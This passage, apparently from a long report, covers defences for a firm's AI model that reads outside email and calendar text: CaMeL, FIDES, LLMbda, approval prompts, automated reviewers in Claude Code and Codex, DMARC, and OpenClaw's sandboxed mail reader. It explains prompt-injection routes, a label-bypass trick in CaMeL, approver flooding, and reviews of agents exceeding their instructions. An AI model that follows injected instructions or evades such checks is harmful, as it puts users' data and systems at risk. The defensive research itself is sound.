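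For the colleague's email, the form could have one field for the script, with four permitted names, and one for the month. The main session would receive "monthly report, March" but not the email itself. A malicious email could still make the branch pick the wrong script or month, because the format check doesn't test whether the answer is right. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore let whoever runs the system decide whether to trust the completed form. If the firm trusts it, the email can influence the choice from a short list (level 3) but can't supply its own command.

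Discarding a branch removes its text, not its actions. If it sent an email before the software closed it, the email stays sent.

### Leaks in CaMeL, and what a proof can guarantee

Labels protect only what the software tracks, and it is easy to miss something. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two ways for secrets to leak from CaMeL.

In their example, an injected instruction tries to reveal whether a customer's bank balance is above some threshold. If a program directly said "if the balance is high, send an email", CaMeL would block the email, because sending it depends on a secret. But an attacker can take a detour through two variables, `tmp` and `rich`, which both start as true and public:

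1. If the balance is above the threshold, set `tmp` to false.
2. If `tmp` is true, set `rich` to false.
3. If `rich` is true, send the email.

When the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false, so the program skips the assignment in step 2. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when an assignment actually runs, so `rich` stays public even though its value now reveals the secret. CaMeL then allows the email to be sent. Computer scientists have known about this trick since the 1970s.

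The other leak involves retries. When a plan fails, ordinary Python code outside CaMeL's tracking starts another attempt. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about it. Repeated attempts can reveal more, and twenty answers are enough to identify one number among a million.

Both leaks concern secrecy. Garby and colleagues also briefly mention a flaw that matters more to the firm. When a program inserts an untrusted value into fixed text, CaMeL treats the result as trusted. Programs often build shell commands this way, so a stranger's text could end up in a command that CaMeL labels as trusted.

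Developers can fix each flaw once someone finds it, but they can't easily tell whether others remain. Garby and colleagues respond with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. They prove that it has a property called noninterference, which for integrity means that if two runs differ only in what outsiders wrote, everything the program labels as trusted should come out the same.

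Language models give varying answers, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of each trusted result in the two runs. The theorem says that a single set of probabilities, adding up to no more than 1, is at least as large as both μ and ν for every result. It follows that:

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ (the chance that the first run never finishes + the chance that the second never finishes)

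If both runs always finish, outside text has no effect on trusted results. If each fails to finish 2% of the time, outside text can change the probability of any trusted result by at most two percentage points. Garby and colleagues checked the proof by computer, and the proof covers the interpreter that actually calls the language model. FIDES has a comparable theorem for one fixed way of running an agent, while CaMeL has none.

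The guarantee still assumes that people have labelled the sources correctly and put checks on the dangerous tools. It also has a deliberate exception that lets a program "endorse" outside data, which relabels it as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement can't leak secrets, but it can't preserve integrity, because its purpose is to override it. If the firm's assistant endorsed the stranger's command, the command would reach the shell without violating the theorem.

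### What the designs block, and what they cost

Most of these systems have results on *AgentDojo*, a benchmark that measures both an assistant's usefulness and its resistance to prompt injection (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; travel booking; and banking. In one task, the assistant must say how many appointments the user has today. The benchmark places hostile text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. This text is meant to make the assistant act for the attacker, for example by sending them the user's security code.

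Ordinary code then checks whether the assistant completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the hostile text might fool it too. The original version had 629 pairings of a task with an attack, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) now counts over 900. The settings mainly involve messages, bookings and payments, so the results provide little direct evidence about shell commands.

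| System and test | Successful attacks with checks on | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, AgentDojo | None | 8% more than a basic assistant under the same policies, using GPT-4o; 16% more using o1 |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo banking tasks, rerun by Garby and colleagues with GPT-5.2 | None in 231 completed runs | 37.5%, against 66.7% with policy checks off |
| Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, same banking tasks | 2 in 1,296 runs | 65% to 75%, depending on the model |
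| SPA, AgentDojo | None in 949 runs | 29.0%, against 53.0% with label checks off |
| SPA, AgentDojo tasks split over several requests | 0.2% | 35.3%, against 62.5% with label checks off |

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks, and on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office scenarios. They left out AgentDojo because current models resist its standard attacks even without a defence. On AgentThreatBench, APPA allowed no successful attacks in 720 runs and completed 64% to 77% of tasks. On Bench-Corp, it allowed none in 600 runs and completed 88% to 90%.

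The security results are impressive, but not all of them show that the labels stopped the attacks. With its label checks off, SPA still fixed the plan in advance, and attackers succeeded in only 0.4% of AgentDojo runs. The checks stopped those last few attacks but lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. Girrens and Wang also used only one type of attack, which they describe as a weak test of delayed attacks through memory. The label checks could matter much more against an attacker who worked around a fixed plan. FIDES gives some evidence of this, since Costa and colleagues found that every planner they tested, including their own, allowed practical attacks with the policies off.

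The claim that FIDES stopped everything also needs a small qualification because, as Garby and colleagues note, Costa's team set aside two of AgentDojo's attacks as outside the scope of their policies. One of these attacks counts as successful if the assistant merely quotes a hotel review word for word.

The loss of usefulness is easier to see. With the checks on, CaMeL and SPA each failed almost half of the tasks they could otherwise complete. In SPA, 53% of runs ended because a plan broke a label rule, usually by passing outside data to a tool that required trusted input. Girrens and Wang used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, so a stronger one might complete more tasks overall, but the same rules would still apply.

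Randori did better because its planning model is allowed to endorse outside data. The model writes the endorsements into the plan before reading anything, then tests the plan on artificial data until it works, which avoids leaks through retries. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, task completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. But the banking set has only 16 tasks, and the margin of error on the 75% figure is about 20 points either way.

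APPA's results suggest that recovery makes strict labels workable. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, removing the temporary branches cut completed tasks from 88% to 56.5%, and removing the list of remedies cut them to 35%. No attacks succeeded in either case, although they succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of runs when the assistant was unguarded.

Kravchenko and colleagues also report that APPA completed far more of the Bench-Corp tasks than FIDES, and that attacks on FIDES succeeded in up to 35% of runs. On AgentThreatBench, APPA usually did better too, but FIDES completed more tasks with one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. But the researchers set up FIDES themselves, and its policies didn't include some of the restrictions that Bench-Corp tests, such as sending a document only to one exact recipient. This evidence isn't enough for a firm to choose between the two systems.

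Much of this work is also very new. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how researchers track what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify CaMeL as peer reviewed and FIDES as an unreviewed preprint. They advise readers to give less weight to conclusions about this area than to those in better-reviewed fields.

### When the plan depends on what an outsider wrote

All of the designs handle requests like "take care of it" poorly. Costa and colleagues explain why by distinguishing two kinds of task. A task is "data independent" if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it whatever data the assistant finds. "Save a copy of my latest email" is data independent because the assistant can read the email and write the file without knowing what the email says.

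If a user tells the assistant to "take care of" a calendar entry, the assistant can't finish its plan until something has read the entry. A lunch appointment may need no action, while a request for figures means reading files and sending an email. Costa and colleagues use almost the same example, a request to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app.

FIDES allows a designer to let the planning model read the entry, but doing so lowers the context's label and makes the shell unavailable. The designer can instead have the quarantined model sort the entry into one of several known types, each with a prepared response. This works only for requests that someone anticipated, and much of an assistant's appeal is that it can handle unexpected ones.

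The planning model can also write a plan that follows any instructions in the data it reads. Garby and colleagues saw this when they ran CaMeL without its policy checks. In one banking task, the user asks the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. Nothing outside had altered the plan, but it let whoever wrote the file choose which tools were called, and an attack succeeded. All four successful attacks on SPA without label checks came from one banking task, which has the same number in AgentDojo's list as the task Garby and colleagues described.

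In both of Randori's failures, the user asked it to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues consider this a kind of attack that information-flow control cannot address. The only defence labels offer is to refuse all payments based on the file, including genuine ones.

AgentDojo may understate how often this problem comes up. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which puts more emphasis on plans that change along the way and on helpful third-party instructions like the colleague's email.

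Under the definition in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), every action should trace back to an instruction from the user, but a user may explicitly delegate trust to outside content, for example by saying "follow this recipe". Actions that the content calls for are then authorised within the scope of that delegation. It is unclear whether "take care of it" delegates trust, and the phrase states no scope. A generous reading would mean the owner authorised the stranger's command, while a strict one would mean she didn't even authorise the assistant to act on her colleague's invitation. Software that tracks labels perfectly may still be unable to determine which she meant.

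Qu and colleagues also point out that outside text can mislead an assistant without containing any instruction. An email that falsely says last month's report had errors might lead the quarantined model to choose "rerun the report" from the permitted list. CaMeL doesn't prevent this, because every call the assistant makes is permitted.

A short list at least limits what such an email can do. Choosing one of n options conveys at most log₂ n bits, so an outsider who controls the choice among four scripts controls two bits and can't write a command. But if one of the four scripts deletes old client records, two bits are enough to delete them. The firm should list a script only if it would accept a stranger choosing when to run it.

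Anything else the colleague might ask for needs an exception, and someone has to decide when to grant it. Kravchenko and colleagues explain that in Prudentia, the system described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the assistant itself decides whether to endorse outside data or ask a person for approval. For a shell command, the firm would be safer if the assistant always had to ask the owner, provided she reads what she approves.

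## Asking the user before code runs

An approval prompt pauses the assistant until the user allows or refuses its next action. LayerX and Anthropic disagreed about whether it was enough for the user to consent once, early on. More frequent prompts help only if they contain what the user needs to know and the user reads them.

### What the prompt has to show

Suppose the firm's assistant has read the stranger's invitation and is about to run the command in it. If the prompt only names the shell tool and asks "Allow?", the owner can't tell that a stranger's text came first. To agree to the whole chain, she would need something like this:

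| Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Her request | "Check my latest events and take care of it" |
| Exact command | The full text, including the web address it downloads from |
| Effects | Downloads a project and runs its build file, which can read, change or delete anything in her account |
| Outside text already read | An invitation titled "To do", from an address outside the firm, with a link to open it |

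The exact command often tells the user little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 user reports, found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. One example is a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. For the monthly report, the assistant could confirm in the prompt that the script hasn't changed since the owner last ran it. For a project that the assistant hasn't downloaded yet, nobody can list the effects, and the assistant should tell the user this in the prompt.

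The prompt's line about outside text should list every outside message that could have influenced the command. Software can record that the assistant read the invitation before it wrote the command, but it can't prove that the invitation led to the command.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this history matters. A user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine, so the user can spot the problem only by learning where the report's contents came from.

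The team tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
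| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the study was too small to rule out that the last two prompts worked equally well. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two prompts.

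Even the best prompt let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. If each attempt by a stranger had an independent 24% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 75% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because the owner might become suspicious after the first attempt, but a stranger can also send more than five invitations.

Hossain and colleagues also tested their tracking software by having it block actions automatically, without asking anyone. This cut one agent's rate of unsafe actions from 43.3% to 5.0%. The test was separate, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the volunteers', but the result supports blocking clear violations outright and asking the owner only about cases that need her judgement.

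### Keeping the approval out of the assistant's reach

The assistant shouldn't write the approval prompt, because the text that misled it could also affect its description of the command. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent blind-copies an attacker without mentioning it. All 15 language models acting as approvers approved the email when they saw the agent's own description, but all of them refused when ordinary software built the prompt from the actual tool call.

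In the wider set of attacks, the software-built prompt raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so it is unclear how often a busy owner would notice the extra address.

An approval must also apply only to the exact action the user saw. European payment rules similarly require the code that authorises a payment to be tied to the amount and the recipient, so that changing either makes the code invalid. Kodathala and colleagues were able to check for this kind of protection in eight systems for running agents. In four of them, the action could be changed after the user approved it. In such a system, the firm's owner could approve the March report and end up running a different script.

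In July 2026, security researchers showed that a browser assistant would accept clicks no human had made (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). The software that receives an approval must therefore verify that a person gave it, and neither the assistant nor other programs should be able to give one.

The assistant could send the approval prompt to a separate phone, but in Kodathala and colleagues' experiments this added no measurable protection over a trusted prompt on the same computer. The firm could start with the on-computer prompt, which is simpler. However, once a malicious command has run on the computer, the owner can no longer rely on prompts shown there.

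### How often to ask

Suppose the firm's assistant runs code 40 times in a day, over five sessions. Three runs come after the assistant has read outside text, two after emails and one after a calendar entry. How often the assistant asks the user for approval depends on what triggers a request and how much each approval covers.

| When the assistant asks | Prompts that day | What one approval covers |
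|---|---|---|
| Before every run | 40 | One command |
| Before each run that follows outside text | 3 | One command |
| Once per session | 5 | Every later command in that session |
| Once per source-and-tool pair | 2 on the first day, then none | Every later command that follows text from that source |
| Never, because of a standing permission | 0 | Every command, whatever led to it |

At 33 seconds each, 40 prompts would take the owner about 22 minutes a day, and three would take less than two.

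Approval per session can become outdated within hours. If the owner approves the report script at nine and the assistant reads a stranger's invitation at ten, the approval still applies. Approval per pair is more specific but, like LayerX's consent rule, it covers later messages from anyone. The firm would do better to use the pair only to decide when to ask, and to make each approval cover one command.

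Reducing 40 prompts to three requires software that tracks sources. If the software misses a source, such as an attachment saved last week, the dangerous command runs without a prompt and the owner sees nothing unusual. The reduction also depends on keeping outside text out of most sessions. If she started the day with her inbox and did all her work in that session, a trust label that can only fall would produce 40 prompts again. Separate sessions or a system like FIDES would avoid this.

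### How people answer

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these rates alone don't prove that people are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to give some requests more thought.

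Anthropic also reports a direct test, in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

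The study is good evidence of fatigue, but fatigue isn't the whole problem. Three prompts a day might keep the owner from getting as careless as the testers were after 50, but people who had seen few prompts still missed most of the dangerous commands. The firm therefore needs better prompts as well as fewer of them. The testers were working in a test environment, and may have cared less about it than about their own files. Anthropic used the study to support replacing these prompts, and doesn't report testing a prompt that named an outside message.

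Other experiments found that people overlook problems when an agent appears to be doing its job. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with compromised agents. In one task, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's hiring advice. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and technical experts sometimes did worse than non-experts. Security warnings often made people trust the agent more. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the user's work and are easy to check, so the owner's prompt should link to the invitation itself.

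In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people doing programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily found faults that caused a visible failure, but they often missed silent ones and still felt confident. They were reviewing finished work rather than approving commands, but the result suggests a similar risk for the firm. If a malicious command also produces the report the owner wanted, she has no obvious reason to investigate.

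Many users turn off at least some of these prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of the rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Users seem more likely to skip individual approvals as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that the figure passes 40% by about 750 sessions. Some of these users may have learned which tasks are safe to leave alone, but a rule that requires 40 approvals a day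 gives the firm's owner a strong reason to turn it off.

### Automated reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI now use a second AI model to answer many approval prompts in the user's place. In Claude Code this is called auto mode. Read-only actions and file edits inside the user's project go ahead without review. The second model checks most other actions, including shell commands. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. If it blocks an action, Claude can try a safer approach.

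The reviewer sees the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the tool results, so a stranger's email can't reach the reviewer directly. A separate scanner checks incoming text for attempts to redirect Claude and adds a warning if it finds one.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, and the reviewer checks only requests to go beyond it. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds another way to continue after four of the refusals and asks the user about the other three, so the user gets three prompts instead of 720.

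The published error rates vary greatly with the test:

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions; 10,000 ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Claude Code | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
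| Claude Code | Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks | 70.3% of those it reviewed; 81.0% overall | 31.9% of those it reviewed |
| Codex | Artificial cases of Codex exceeding its instructions | 9.7% | Not reported for this test |
| Codex | Artificial prompt injections meant to run code or steal data | 0.7% | Not reported for this test |

The 17% figure represents about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The much higher figures come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode. The test was designed around tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk wasn't, so its results apply to requests close to "take care of it" rather than to ordinary use. Anthropic found a similar weakness in the misses it examined, where the reviewer usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the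 user as having consented to it.

Ji and colleagues also found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something bypassed the reviewer because they were file edits inside the project. If the monthly report script were in the project folder, the reviewer would not check the firm's paths through the file-writing tool.

Auto mode would probably have blocked LayerX's calendar command, because by default it blocks running code from an outside project. But its reviewer gets no information about where a request came from. If the owner said "deal with my inbox" and the assistant then tried to run the report script, the reviewer's input would be the same whether the request came from her colleague or a stranger. An automated reviewer can therefore stop many harmful commands, but it can't enforce a rule about who may influence them.

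Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, also tested both products against prompt injection, running 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average even with permission checks bypassed, so the models' own resistance accounts for most of this result. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with the automated reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated. The attacks aimed at outcomes such as data theft and fraud, so the results don't measure how well either product protects a shell specifically.

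Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers could mislead Codex's reviewer into approving commands. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends isolated environments. For the firm, an automated reviewer is probably better than an owner who approves everything, but it doesn't replace a block on outsiders' commands. It also isn't reliable enough to replace a person's approval under Meta's Rule of Two.

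### Permission settings in Claude and Codex

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. A project's own settings can't turn on auto mode or bypass permission checks, which prevents a downloaded project from loosening the user's permissions. Auto mode also ignores standing rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, but those rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

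On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. In *Claude*, a note on connectors, the developer Hartherz warns that auto mode treats the "Needs approval" setting as permission. This is one developer's observation, so the firm should test the setting on its own connectors with a harmless command. "Blocked" is the safer setting for a shell connector the firm doesn't need.

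Anthropic suggests that administrators could use its per-tool controls to, for example, let Claude search and summarise email but not send it. This would limit data theft, but it wouldn't stop an email from influencing which commands run in the shell.

Other Claude products divide permission differently. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes how users can approve a single action or all future actions on a website, though some websites always require approval for each action. In shared channels, Claude can use a person's connectors only for requests that person made, according to Anthropic's *Personal connectors*. This is closer to the NCSC's privilege rule because permission depends on who is asking. But a stranger's text could still influence what Claude does if the person's request led Claude to read it.

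By default, Codex can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. It asks the user before going beyond these limits. Users can have an automated reviewer answer these requests instead, or choose full access, which removes the sandbox's restrictions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer has nothing to review when the approval policy is set to "never". Someone who chose "never" expecting the reviewer to take over would get no review.

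These settings control permission by tool, website, requester or sandbox boundary. None of them provides the three-prompt arrangement, which asks the owner only when a command follows outside text. To get it, the firm would need software that tracks sources and can pause a tool call.

### When nobody is there to ask

If an assistant handles email overnight and nobody is there to answer a prompt, the software must treat the lack of a reply as a refusal. Claude Code's auto mode normally asks the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In an unattended run, it ends the process instead. This stops an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions, but a dangerous action still runs if auto mode's reviewer approves it.

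The firm could have the assistant save its requests for the morning. The owner would then see each exact command and the messages that came before it, and the assistant would check that nothing relevant had changed before running it. But an attacker could fill the queue. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, flooding a simulated human approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even with their protected prompts. They recommend capping the number of waiting requests, merging duplicates and locking out a requester after repeated refusals.

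For predictable work, the owner can approve a narrow range of actions in advance. Kodathala and colleagues describe permissions that fix every detail except those the owner chooses to leave open, and that expire after a set time or number of uses. The owner could allow one run of the unchanged report script before Friday, for either February or March. An email could then affect when the script ran and which of the two months it covered, but she would have to review any other command.

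## Allowing some messages to start code: known senders and isolated execution

The colleague's email asking for the monthly report is a good candidate for an exception. The owner wrote the script, the colleague has a reason to ask for the report, and the owner would probably approve every such request. Before letting the script run without her approval, the firm needs to check who sent the email. Because that check can fail, the firm also has to limit what the sender can specify and what the code can access.

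### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC establish

The basic email protocols let a sending computer put almost any address on a message. Three later standards help receivers detect some forgeries. All three work with domains, such as the part of an email address after the @ sign.

*Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) explains how a domain's owner can publish which computers may send mail in the domain's name. The receiving computer then checks whether the message came from one of them.

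DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to the message. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) describes the signature as a way for a domain to claim "some responsibility" for a message. The receiver looks up the domain's public key and uses it to check the signature. But anyone who owns a domain can sign mail with it, so an attacker's email can carry a valid signature from the attacker's own domain.

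SPF and DKIM can each succeed for a domain other than the one in the From line, which is the one people see. But under the current DMARC standard, set out in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeded for a domain that matches the From line's domain.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
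|---|---|---|
| SPF | The sending computer may send mail for the domain in the return address | Whether the From line shows the same domain |
| DKIM | The signing domain took some responsibility, and the signed content hasn't changed since | Whether the signer has any connection with the apparent author |
| DMARC | The domain in the From line authorised the message | Which person wrote it, and whether its content is safe |

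If an email from the colleague's address passes DMARC, it probably came through the firm's mail system, but that doesn't prove she wrote it. Herr and Levine state that DMARC doesn't validate the part of the address before the @ sign. If the firm's mail system lets another employee send from her address, his email will pass too. So will an email from a thief who has her password, because the firm's own server sends it.

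Her genuine emails can contain other people's words too. If she forwards a supplier's message with the note "can you deal with this?", the firm's server signs the supplier's text along with hers. According to Crocker and colleagues, a valid signature shows that the signed content hasn't changed since the domain signed it, and nothing more about its integrity. The signature therefore can't show which sentences she typed.

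A stranger can also pass DMARC using a domain he owns and set his display name to the colleague's name, or he can register a domain that looks like the firm's. Herr and Levine exclude both tricks from DMARC's scope, so the firm's software has to compare the complete address with a list of known senders and ignore the display name.

Subdomains are a less obvious problem, because DMARC by default accepts a match between different subdomains of the same organisation. In an example from Herr and Levine, an attacker who controls `evil.example.com` sends mail as `foo@example.com`, and the mail passes DMARC. The firm could be exposed if it once gave a web designer control of a subdomain and forgot about it. It can prevent this by requiring an exact match, which the standard calls strict alignment.

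The firm can't assume that every email in its inbox has passed these checks, because receivers don't have to reject mail that fails. Genuine mail can also fail, for instance after passing through a mailing list, so a failed check is a reason to ask the owner rather than proof of an attack.

S/MIME gives stronger proof of the sender by letting an individual sign a message. But each person needs a key that others can verify, and Herr and Levine report that S/MIME is widely used only in certain sectors, such as government. Even a personal signature wouldn't separate the colleague's words from the supplier's text she had pasted into the message.

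### Who organised a calendar entry

A calendar invitation names an organiser, but this name is weaker evidence than the From line of an authenticated email. According to CalConnect (2019), an industry association for calendar software, calendar systems from different providers mostly exchange invitations by email. The organiser's name is inside the attached event. Either the organiser or their calendar system can send the email, so its sender may not be the organiser.

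The IETF publishes the rules for emailed invitations. According to its security review of a draft of those rules, authenticating the organiser relies on signatures attached to the invitation, and the sender of the email "is not relevant to the authentication". A DMARC pass on the email therefore doesn't authenticate the organiser, and without a signature the organiser's name is unverified.

Providers can identify an event's organiser more reliably when both people use the same calendar service, because the service knows which account created the event. But a calendar tool may not show the assistant whether the organiser's name came from a logged-in account or an unsigned email. *Mitigation of iTIP threats*, part of a calendar standard, lists forging an organiser and replacing one without permission as threats that calendar systems have to address. CalConnect's *iMIP and Security issues*,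 a guide for developers, recommends checking emailed events before adding them to a calendar, but notes that it still lacks a step-by-step method.

The event's description has the same weakness as the body of an email. The colleague, or her assistant, may have copied it from an outsider's message. The description can also change after the user accepts the event, because the invitation standard, *iMIP* (Melnikov, 2010), uses the same type of message to create and modify events. The assistant could read different text on Thursday from what the user approved on Monday.

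The firm gains little by accepting these problems, because calendar entries don't need permission to start code. The computer's ordinary scheduler can run the report each month, and the colleague can request any extra run by email.

### A fixed menu of jobs

Even with a reliable sender check, the firm shouldn't execute commands taken from the colleague's email. It can instead let the colleague choose from a short list of named jobs. For example, the colleague could request the March report by sending an email with the subject "RUN monthly-report 2026-03". A small program that the owner has approved would read the subject, look up the job and start the corresponding script.

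This keeps the email at influence level 2. The sender can pick a job and a month but can't supply code, and the program ignores the email's body, quoted text and attachments. A supplier's instruction further down the thread has no effect because no model reads it.

The program still has to handle the month carefully. If it pasted whatever followed the job's name into a shell command, the sender could write "2026-03; delete-clients", and the shell would treat the semicolon as the end of one command and run delete-clients as another. This would move the email from level 2 to level 4 through the same mistake that causes SQL injection. The program should accept only a year and month in the expected format and pass them to the script as a separate value.

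Companies used this arrangement before they had AI assistants. Cisco's *Email Rule* describes how administrators can have an incoming email start a predefined workflow. Safe Software's *Email* describes a similar trigger that can select messages by a phrase or pattern in the subject line. With a subject filter alone, anyone who learned the phrase could start the job, so the firm needs the sender check as well.

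A fixed format is less convenient than ordinary English. If the colleague wrote, "The March figures have changed, could you redo the report?", the program would do nothing. A model could read her email and choose from the menu, but that would bring the request back to level 3. With only one job on the menu, it is easier to give her the right subject line to copy.

Repeated requests also need a limit. An attacker who obtained one genuine email could send it again with its signature intact, and Crocker and colleagues list replay among DKIM's security considerations. The program can record each message's identifier and run each message's job only once. A daily limit would restrict how many jobs an attacker could start by sending new messages from a stolen account.

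The program should also save the report in a fixed folder that the colleague can already open. If it instead replied to whatever address the email gave, a forged request could send the firm's figures to a stranger, even if it contained no malicious code.

With these limits in place, weaknesses in DMARC matter much less. A successful forger could make the firm produce a report it didn't need, wasting a few minutes of computer time. If the job paid suppliers or deleted old records, the same forgery could be disastrous, so a passing domain check would be far too little evidence to run it. The firm should leave such jobs off the menu or put them on an internal web page where the colleague must log in and confirm the request.

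### OpenClaw's restricted mail reader

The menu program handles only one kind of email, so the assistant still has to read the rest of the inbox, where most messages come from people the firm hasn't checked. The documentation for OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Cline's attacker installed on users' computers, describes a way to read such mail when its arrival starts the agent automatically.

OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* describes a setup in which Gmail reports new mail through Google's Pub/Sub messaging service to a small program called a watcher. The watcher forwards the email to the gateway, OpenClaw's central program, which then starts a separate agent, `mail_reader`, instead of the user's main agent.

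The recommended reader has almost no power:

- It runs in a sandbox, with a new one for each email.
- The sandbox has no access to the main agent's working folder.
- The only tool it may call reports the status of its own session.
- The configuration explicitly blocks files, shell commands, web access, the browser, scheduled jobs and changes to the gateway.
- Its prompt tells it to summarise the email and not to follow any links or instructions inside.

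A stranger's email can mislead the reader into writing a false summary, but the reader can't run the stranger's command. A new session for each email also keeps one message from affecting how the reader treats the next.

None of this happens automatically. OpenClaw warns that the set-up wizard connects Gmail but doesn't create the reader. Unless the user adds a rule that names the reader, incoming mail goes to the default agent, with all of that agent's tools. Each email still gets its own conversation, but this doesn't restrict the tools. The firm could complete the wizard, mistake the separate conversations for isolation, and leave every sender with a possible way to run shell commands.

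A free-text summary from the reader agent could also carry a stranger's command out of the sandbox to an agent with a shell. OpenClaw lets its agents contact one another by default, and its guide recommends turning this off or limiting which agents can communicate.

To test the boundary, OpenClaw suggests sending an email from another account with a harmless instruction, such as to follow a link and run a command. The user then checks the session record. If the agent tried to do either, the test failed, even if the sandbox stopped it. Passing one test shows that the email reached the right agent, but not that the model would resist a cleverer message. The firm should also check which tools the reader agent has, since it can't use a tool it doesn't have.

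Sandboxes and sender lists can have flaws. GitLab's advisory database records one that let OpenClaw start a control channel for its sandboxed browser without requiring a login. Another flaw let people approved for private messages also pass the sender-list check for group chats. The firm must therefore keep the software up to date and avoid relying on either protection alone.

### Wrapping outside content

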